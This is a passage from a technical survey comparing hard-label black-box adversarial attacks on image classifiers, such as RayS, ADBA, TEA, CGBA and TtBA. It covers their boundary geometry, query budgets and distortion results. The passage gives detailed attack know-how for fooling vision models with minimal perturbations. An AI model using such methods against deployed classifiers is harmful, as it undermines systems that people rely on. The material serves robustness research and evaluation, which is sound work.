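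DACES starts its search at the source image and widens the distribution each generation until it finds a misclassified candidate. It starts to move the centre only after that. The perturbation is therefore small from the outset.

Checking all 23 labels in every generation would be expensive, so DACES changes the number it checks:

- While the population is far from the boundary, it queries only the candidate closest to the source.
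- Once the closest candidate has failed, it queries about the closest 30%.
- When at least three quarters of those fail, it queries the whole population.

It treats candidates it has not queried as successes. Saving queries early lets it run 80% more generations on the same budget. Like HopSkipJump with its growing batches, it uses more queries per round late in the search.

Duwe compared DACES with four other attacks in untargeted tests on 200 images per network, with 30,000 queries each. The average distortion over the whole run and seven ImageNet networks was 4.9 for DACES, 6.2 for HopSkipJump and 8.5 for Evolutionary Attack. DACES had the lowest median distortion on two residual networks at every budget above 3,000 queries. But CGBA-H, which estimates boundary normals, did better than DACES on VGG-16 and a vision transformer for most or all of the run.

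Sampling fewer dimensions may explain much of DACES's lead over HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, DACES searched a small grid of changes, while standard HopSkipJump sampled from the full image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, both methods searched every dimension. DACES's average distortion on the three convolutional networks was about 0.7, higher than HopSkipJump's 0.2 and Evolutionary Attack's 0.6. The comparison did not include QEBA, which gives HopSkipJump a smaller search space.

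DACES seems to find images that other attacks miss. When Duwe took the best result from all five attacks for each ImageNet image, the average distortion was 1.44, compared with 2.26 without DACES. An evaluator who already runs several attacks would therefore gain from adding a different kind of search, even if it isn't the best on average.

### Flipping blocks of signs

RayS, introduced in 2020, searches only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount r, either up or down. Each direction is therefore a list of plus and minus signs. RayS measures a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel value, which here is r, so it looks for the list that succeeds with the smallest r.

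RayS starts with every sign positive. It divides the signs into large blocks and flips one block at a time, keeping a flip if it reduces r. After trying every block, it halves the block size and repeats.

A flat boundary shows why this works. Suppose an image succeeds once a weighted sum of its pixel changes reaches c, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. For a list of signs d, the required change is

r = c / (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …).

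With c = 1 and weights 4, 1, −2 and −1, the all-positive list gives r = 1/2. Flipping the last two signs gives r = 1/8, the smallest possible value. Flipping a block's signs reduces r whenever the block's contribution to the sum is negative, so the attack can find useful signs by comparing radii, without measuring the weights.

Flipping a whole block works poorly when its weights conflict. A block with weights 4 and −3 contributes 1, so flipping both signs makes the result worse, although flipping only the second would improve it. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. They found that among the largest 2% of gradient components, the sign typically changed from one pixel to the next in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers, so large blocks miss many useful flips.

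Smaller blocks avoid the conflict but take more queries. Each level has twice as many blocks as the last, and each flip has a smaller effect. Even at one query per flip, a 10,000-query attack on a 224 × 224 colour image would finish only the levels with blocks of about 37 values or more. RayS can therefore slow down late in the search even when there is no plateau.

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well the final signs match those of the true gradient. The bound weakens as errors in choosing blocks accumulate. Their attack, DPAttack (2026), tries to reduce these errors by starting from a pattern based on the source image's frequencies. It treats each run of equal signs in that pattern as one unit, which leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units on ImageNet instead of 150,528 values.

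The starting pattern gives DPAttack a large early advantage over RayS. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, it first crossed the boundary at an average r of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS. With each pixel change limited to 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images after 50 queries and RayS on 16.5%. After 5,000 queries, both succeeded on every image.

These success rates show whether a search keeps finding solutions, but not which attack gets closer to the minimum, since an attack can stop as soon as r is within the limit. Against a version of CLIP under the same limit, RayS succeeded on 51% of images after 1,000 queries, 82% after 6,000 and 96.5% after 30,000. HopSkipJump's success rate rose only from 25% to 37.5% between 1,000 and 30,000 queries.

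Targeted attacks are much harder for RayS because its first direction contains no information about the target class. Yuan and colleagues found that RayS succeeded on 93.4% of ImageNet images in untargeted attacks with a limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, but on none in targeted attacks, even with a limit of 0.2. Their attack, GuidedRay, alters copies of an image from the target class, for example by rotating or cropping them, and converts each copy into a list of signs to use as a direction. It checks one point along each direction and starts RayS's search from the first direction whose point has the target label.

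Most of GuidedRay's failures on ImageNet occurred before refinement could begin, but Yuan and colleagues tested refinement separately by replacing RayS's ordered blocks with blocks of random position and length. After 5,000 queries, targeted success fell from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. Working systematically from large blocks to small ones was better than choosing blocks at random, at least for attacks that flip signs.

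### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

RayS measures r for a new direction by binary search, which takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these queries by comparing two candidate directions directly.

The attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately, giving two new directions, and tests both at the current best radius. If both fail, it keeps the old direction. If only one succeeds, that direction becomes the new best. If both succeed, the attack tries a smaller radius, and then raises or lowers it until one direction succeeds and the other fails. It stops this search when the remaining interval is 0.002 or less.

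The best trial radius is one within which each direction has an even chance of crossing the decision boundary. If each direction does so with probability a, independently of the other, a trial separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is highest, at one half, when a is one half, so a comparison then takes two trials on average, or four queries. ADBA-md, a version of the attack that chooses its radii from an estimated distribution of boundary distances, used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet networks, slightly fewer than predicted.

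In untargeted attacks with a limit of 0.05, ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images for every network. On a 50-layer residual network, its successful attacks took 686 queries on average, compared with 1,244 for RayS.

Saving these queries has a drawback that could matter more near the optimum. The best direction succeeds at the stored radius, but its true boundary may be closer. When a single candidate succeeds at that radius, it replaces the old direction even if the old one was better. Wang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that checking against the old direction doubled the number of queries and brought little improvement. Those tests suit an attack that stops at 0.05. An attack looking for the smallest possible change would eventually need finer measurements to compare directions whose radii differ by less than 0.002.

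### Gradients first or patches first

RamBoAttack starts with gradient estimation partly because BlockDescent is slower. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) recommends the opposite order. Its attack, TEA, starts with moves much like BlockDescent's and estimates the boundary normal only after the image has reached a narrow part of the target region.

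TEA first finds the edges in the target-class image, which help a network recognise objects. It moves the rest of the image towards the source in growing steps until the label changes, then returns to the last image that still had the target label. In one example, this removed about 20% of the distance in 15 queries. TEA then picks random patches where the two images still differ strongly and moves each towards the source while largely preserving the edges. After 25 failed queries in a row, it passes the image to CGBA-H.

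Unlike RamBoAttack's threshold, a rule based on consecutive failures doesn't depend on the units of distortion, but it can trigger by chance. If 10% of patch moves still succeed, there is a 7% chance that all the moves in a given series of 25 will fail. If only 5% succeed, the chance rises to 28%.

On average, TEA switched after about 550 to 600 queries. The table gives median distortions in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pairs. AHA is a random walk whose next steps depend on the results of earlier queries.

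| Queries | ResNet-50: AHA | ResNet-50: CGBA-H | ResNet-50: TEA, then CGBA-H | Vision transformer: AHA | Vision transformer: CGBA-H | Vision transformer: TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 38.5 |
| 5,000 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 20,000 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

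Starting with patches gave a clear lead at 1,000 queries. By 20,000 queries, the lead had shrunk to 4% on ResNet-50, and CGBA-H alone was slightly better on the vision transformer. The early patches saved queries but did not make the final image much better.

The results for AHA are further evidence that random search does not generally catch up with gradient estimation late in an attack. On ResNet-50, AHA was ahead of CGBA-H at 10,000 queries, but over the next 10,000 its median fell by 25%, while CGBA-H's fell by 59%. CGBA-H finished with the lower median on all four networks tested.

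The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because both attacks finish with gradient estimation and the evidence for each concerns a different part of the search. TEA's gains, averaged over ordinary pairs, come in the first few thousand queries. RamBoAttack's gains are largest after about 10,000 queries, on pairs where gradient estimation has stalled.

An attack could use block moves both at the start and after a stall. The TEA paper notes that CGBA-H does not explore again once it is trapped in a narrow region, whereas RamBoAttack would switch to BlockDescent at that point. A direct test would run the same gradient-estimating attack with block moves only at the start, only after a stall, at both points, and at neither, using the same image pairs and total query budget each time.

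## Refinement that uses the shape of the boundary

HopSkipJump uses hundreds of queries for each estimate of the boundary normal, then takes only one step with it. Most of the estimate is noise, so its exact direction is unreliable. But the estimate, the source image and the current boundary point together define a plane. Within that plane, the only unknown is the angle at which to leave the source image, and a binary search can find it in about a dozen queries.

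### Searching along a semicircle

*CGBA* searches this plane along a curve. As before, the current boundary point x lies at distance g from the source image x0 in direction θ. Let n̂ be the estimated normal and ω the angle by which the search turns from θ towards n̂.

A flat boundary cuts the plane in a straight line through x. Let p be the point on this line nearest to x0. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the triangle x0, p, x has a right angle at p. By Thales's theorem, p lies on the circle whose diameter joins x0 and x. This holds for any tilt of the line, so the attack can search the circle for p without knowing the tilt.

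A point on the circle at turn ω is g cos ω from the source. If n̂ points to the correct side, the arc from x to p lies in the successful region and the arc from p to x0 lies outside it. The label changes only at p, where a binary search will find it. Each round has three steps:

1. The attack estimates the normal at x, using 30 probes in the first round and 30√t in round t.
2. It tests points on the semicircle at turns of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, until one fails.
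3. It repeatedly halves the angle between the failed direction and the successful one, until the corresponding points on the semicircle are at most 0.0001 apart.

Every point on the semicircle is closer to the source than x, so a round can't increase the distortion, even if the estimate is poor or the boundary is curved. In the earlier example from round 25, the distortion started 1% above the minimum, and HopSkipJump's step rule raised it to 2.5% above. With the same estimate, the semicircle would lower it to 0.998% above. The gain is tiny because, near the optimum, the estimated normal still adds little to the known direction, however well the attack searches within the plane.

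GeoDA instead moves from the source straight along n̂. If the boundary is flat and at distance b, the ray meets it after a distance of b/γ, where γ is the alignment between n̂ and the true normal. With an alignment of 0.2, that is five times the shortest distance. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, *CGBA* compared this move with the semicircle from the same boundary points, and the semicircle reached lower distortions however many probes were used to estimate the normal.

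If n̂ is completely random, the semicircle lies in a random plane. About half the time the useful turn is on the other side, and the binary search returns to x. The round then wastes its queries but does no other harm. SurFree deliberately uses random planes, so it spends no queries on estimating a normal.

### When the successful region bulges

The semicircle works less well when the successful region bulges towards the source. The arc enters the region at x and leaves it on the far side, so the binary search overshoots the nearest point.

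CGBA-H, the variant for strongly curved boundaries, takes smaller turns. It measures the angle between θ and n̂, then tests points on the semicircle at half that angle, a quarter, an eighth and so on, until one is adversarial. From there it runs a binary search along the straight line to the source image.

For example, suppose the distortion is 1.2, the nearest boundary point is 1 unit away and the attack's estimate of the normal is exact. If the successful region is a disc of radius 0.5, CGBA ends 6% above the minimum and CGBA-H only 0.1% above it. If the boundary is flat, CGBA reaches the minimum and CGBA-H ends 4.4% above it.

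CGBA-H is also more sensitive than CGBA to errors in n̂, because it uses the angle of n̂ to set its trial turns, while CGBA uses n̂ only to choose the plane and the side.

### The optimal tangent point

HopSkipJump takes a step of length R along n̂, then searches back towards the source. In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for a better starting point for that search within distance R of x.

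On a flat boundary, the ray gets shorter as it turns from θ towards the normal, so the best point allows the largest turn without passing the normal. The points at distance R from x on the successful side form a hemisphere, and the largest turn comes from a line through the source that is tangent to it. In three or more dimensions, many such lines exist, but Ma and colleagues prove that the best one lies in the plane of x0, x and n̂, and give a formula for its tangent point.

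Moving to this tangent point turns the search by an angle ω, where sin ω = R/g. In round t, the attack first tries R = g/√t, as HopSkipJump does, and halves R until the tangent point is adversarial. If n̂ is perpendicular to θ, as it nearly is when the estimate is noisy, then in round 4 HopSkipJump's first step turns the search by 26.6°, while the first tangent point tried turns it by 30°. By round 25 the two turns are nearly equal, at 11.3° and 11.5°.

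On a flat boundary, the tangent point also has the advantage that the label check rejects any turn that goes past the best direction in the plane. A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so the tangent point lies on CGBA's semicircle, where a turn succeeds only if it stops short of that direction. HopSkipJump's check doesn't limit the step in this way, because a step along n̂ can succeed however long it is.

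A bulging region causes trouble here too. Its boundary bends away from the flat surface that touches it at x, so a tangent point close to that surface can miss the region. Halving R eventually solves this but also shortens the steps. Generalised Tangent Attack instead replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid, stretched along n̂, which puts the tangent point deeper inside the region. With coordinates measured from x, the ellipsoid has half-width S across the normal and height L along it. If the source is at (x₀, z₀), the tangent point (x_k, z_k) satisfies

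x_k²/S² + z_k²/L² = 1 and x_k·x₀/S² + z_k·z₀/L² = 1.

Ma and colleagues set L equal to R and gave the ellipsoid a height 1.1 times its half-width on ImageNet and 1.5 times on CIFAR-10. The ratio made little difference in their targeted ImageNet tests.

Both versions helped mainly in targeted attacks on ImageNet, where Tangent Attack's mean distortion after 10,000 queries was 9% to 16% below HopSkipJump's on four networks. In untargeted attacks, the two differed by at most about 2%, and in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Tangent Attack was slightly worse on all four networks. Ma and colleagues again found a gain in targeted attacks on Inception-v4 in their later study introducing Prior-OPT, with a mean distortion of 31.5 after 8,000 queries, compared with 39.2 for HopSkipJump.

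Tangent Attack did not pull ahead of HopSkipJump late in the CIFAR-10 runs, when typical distortions were low. It should have if overlong steps were a major obstacle near the optimum, so the flat-boundary calculation probably exaggerates how much HopSkipJump's long steps hurt its performance on real networks.

### Distortions after 20,000 queries

*CGBA* compared these attacks on 1,000 images or image pairs per network. The table gives median distortions after 20,000 queries. The first four result columns are for ImageNet, and the last two are for WRN-40, a CIFAR-10 network. The Tangent Attack results use the generalised version.

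| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | Vision transformer, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | Vision transformer, targeted | WRN-40, untargeted | WRN-40, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.79 | 2.74 | 7.99 | 8.34 | 0.123 | 0.244 |
| Tangent Attack | 1.70 | 2.82 | 7.87 | 8.55 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| GeoDA | 2.20 | 3.38 | – | – | 1.162 | – |
| SurFree | 0.97 | 1.61 | – | – | 0.119 | – |
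| CGBA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 5.38 | 5.48 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| CGBA-H | 0.62 | 0.83 | 4.03 | 4.83 | 0.116 | 0.238 |

In untargeted attacks, CGBA's distortion was 67% lower than HopSkipJump's on ResNet-50 (ImageNet), but only 7% lower on WRN-40 (CIFAR-10). One reason is that CGBA and CGBA-H searched a 56 × 56 space of low-frequency patterns on ImageNet, while every attack searched the full image on CIFAR-10.

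CGBA-H and Tangent Attack refine a point in nearly the same way. Both try smaller and smaller turns until a point succeeds, then search straight towards the source. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CGBA-H had about half of Tangent Attack's targeted distortion, but on two CIFAR-10 networks its distortion was only 2% to 5% lower. Most of its advantage on ImageNet therefore probably comes from sampling fewer dimensions rather than from better geometry.

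The semicircle does seem to help untargeted attacks on ImageNet. In a separate test on 100 images, CGBA reached a median of 1.19 after 10,000 queries, even though it searched a much larger space of 168 × 168 patterns. HopSkipJump's median on ResNet-50 was 2.49 after the same number of queries, but the samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

The same test shows that a subspace can be too small. CGBA with 28 × 28 patterns was ahead of CGBA with 56 × 56 patterns after 5,000 queries (1.43 compared with 1.49) but behind after 10,000 (1.05 compared with 0.88). With about 19 × 19 patterns, it reached only 1.41. The flat-boundary calculation predicted this limit for subspace searches. An attacker who looked only at the first few thousand queries would choose the wrong size.

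In targeted attacks, CGBA started poorly but improved with more queries. On ResNet-50, its median distortion after 1,000 queries was 79.0, compared with 64.3 for HopSkipJump and 56.0 for CGBA-H. It matched HopSkipJump at around 10,000 queries and ended with a much lower median. On both CIFAR-10 networks, CGBA also overtook CGBA-H. *CGBA* explains this by noting that a boundary looks flatter from nearby. The effect of curvature depends on the boundary's radius of curvature relative to its distance from the source, so the same curvature matters less as the distortion falls.

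A better starting point also helped. With one image of the target class, the first boundary point was about 85 units from the source. The attack can instead take 50 such images, test the direction toward each with one query at the smallest boundary distance found so far, and run a binary search only when that query succeeds. This brought the first point more than 30 units closer with about 110 extra queries.

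### Estimating curvature from labels

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, turned the semicircle search into a way to measure curvature. After CGBA has moved from one boundary point to the next, the method assumes that the boundary between them is an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, and each has its own closest point to the source. Together these closest points form a curve from the new boundary point to the source. Taking the old distance as 1 and letting Ω be the turn that CGBA has just made, the curve is

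(tan Ω cos ω − sin ω) r² − r tan Ω + sin ω = 0,

where r is the distance from the source at turn ω.

A second binary search, this time along the curve, finds the crossing where the label changes. The crossing identifies one of the circles and therefore a curvature. The boundary is flat if the crossing is at the new boundary point and bulges if the crossing is closer to the source. The attack then continues from the crossing.

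The estimate is a relative curvature, which is the current distortion divided by the circle's radius. The table gives typical values, converted from the mean logarithms that Sun reports for 50 image pairs.

| Images | Distortion | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 to 4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | Below 10 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 to 40 | 26 | 0.4 |

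These values fit the results for CGBA and CGBA-H. In targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the boundary is nearly flat at low distortion, where CGBA overtakes CGBA-H. On ImageNet, the boundary is still strongly curved below a distortion of 10, and CGBA-H stays ahead. The values conflict with Ma and colleagues' suggestion that the hemisphere did better than the ellipsoid in their targeted attacks because the local boundary is smoother in that setting.

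But the method can exaggerate curvature. A circle through both boundary points can't have a relative curvature above 2/sin Ω, so the highest possible estimate rises as the turn gets smaller. For example, an estimate of 26 is possible only after a turn of less than 4.5°. Near a local minimum, where turns are tiny, estimates can become very large, and Sun discarded any above 1,000. A poorly estimated normal also inflates the curvature estimate. On CIFAR-10, reducing the initial number of probes from 40 to 10 raised the typical curvature estimate by about 35%.

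Sun also checked the estimated normal against a second estimate made entirely within the plane. The two differed by 38° to 48°, depending on the number of probes. The method therefore uses n̂ to choose a plane but not to infer the shape of the boundary inside it.

CDBA, the attack built on this method, tries to avoid running two full searches. It stops the semicircle search early and tests one point on the new curve. If that point is adversarial, it searches along the curve; otherwise, it finishes the semicircle search. It also covers only 75% of the angle between the straight line used by CGBA-H and the full curve, because covering the whole angle sometimes led to a local minimum.

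In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, CDBA's mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. Using the full curve gave 64.2, although it had produced the largest reduction per round in a CIFAR-10 test. The step that reduced distortion most in a single round was therefore not the best for the whole search. A 2% gain at a distortion above 60 is also weak evidence of how well a method refines near the optimum.

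### The two-thirds bridge

TtBA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, finds its angle by mixing the current direction with the normal. The mixture, which they call the bridge direction, is θ + kn̂ scaled to unit length. A small weight k usually shortens the ray, but a large one makes the direction mostly noise and lengthens the ray again. At an intermediate weight, k_bridge, the boundary is exactly as far away as it was along θ.

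TtBA finds k_bridge by binary search, using a single query at the old distance to check whether each trial weight is too large. It then uses two-thirds of k_bridge, which Wang and colleagues observed to be close to the best choice.

A flat boundary would favour a smaller fraction. The unscaled mixture has a component cos φ + kγ along the true normal, where φ is again the angle between θ and that normal. If the noise in n̂ is perpendicular to θ, the mixture's squared length is 1 + k² + 2kγ cos φ. The distance to the boundary along it is therefore

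b · √(1 + k² + 2kγ cos φ) / (cos φ + kγ).

Setting this equal to the old distance, b/cos φ, gives

k_bridge = 2γ cos φ sin²φ / (cos²φ − γ²),

and minimising it gives

k_best = γ sin²φ / (cos φ · (1 − γ²)).

The ratio k_best/k_bridge is (1 − γ²/cos²φ) / (2(1 − γ²)), which is never more than one half. With an alignment of 0.2, it is 0.48 at φ = 45° and approaches 0.5 near the minimum. If the two weights sum to 1 instead, as in (1 − k)θ + kn̂, the best fraction lies between 0.50 and 0.59.

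These formulas require γ to be smaller than cos φ. When the estimate is accurate enough that γ exceeds cos φ, the ray along n̂ is already shorter than the current one, and no positive weight gives a ray of the old length.

Constant curvature doesn't explain the two-thirds finding either. A circular boundary is symmetric about the line from the source through its centre, so the best direction is still halfway in angle between θ and the bridge direction. The distance must instead rise faster after the minimum than it fell before it. This can happen where two flat facets meet. If the distance falls steadily up to the crease and then rises twice as fast, the minimum is two-thirds of the way to the bridge. The boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat facets, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

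Using two-thirds of k_bridge as the weight still works well if the boundary is flat. Near the minimum, this weight is a third larger than the best one, but the excess distance grows with the square of the error, so the step still achieves about 89% of the possible reduction. CGBA would find the best point on a flat boundary with one binary search, whereas TtBA needs a second one to measure its new distance. But TtBA's first search also measures how far the successful region extends at the current distance, which is useful when that region is narrow.

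Wang and colleagues tested TtBA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They report that it outperformed leading targeted and untargeted attacks on most of the datasets and networks.

### Detecting and escaping a local optimum

Wang and colleagues also use the weight k_bridge to detect when the search is stuck and to guide it towards a better direction. In the flat formula, φ is zero at a minimum, and so is k_bridge, because mixing in a noisy normal makes the ray longer. On an exact plateau, no weight changes the distance, so the binary search runs to the end of its range. The weight can therefore distinguish two kinds of stall that look the same on a distortion curve.

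A small k_bridge doesn't prove a local minimum, because a poor normal estimate also lowers it. With 200 probes on a 224 × 224 colour image, the alignment is about 0.029, and k_bridge is 0.04 when the distortion is still 41% above the minimum. On a 32 × 32 image, where the alignment is 0.20, k_bridge doesn't fall to 0.04 until the distortion is 5% above the minimum. A strongly bulging region also lowers k_bridge, because the turning ray soon reaches the region's far side.

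More probes would help separate these cases. When alignment is low, using four times as many probes roughly doubles both the alignment and k_bridge. At a true minimum, k_bridge stays at zero.

Escaping a poor local minimum is harder than detecting one. In the earlier example with two valleys, a search stuck in the worse valley has to turn by about 37° before it finds a shorter ray, passing through directions in which the boundary is almost twice as far away. The local normal doesn't show which way to turn, because at a smooth minimum it points along the current direction. An escape move therefore needs a direction from another source, and must either jump the whole way or temporarily accept a longer ray.
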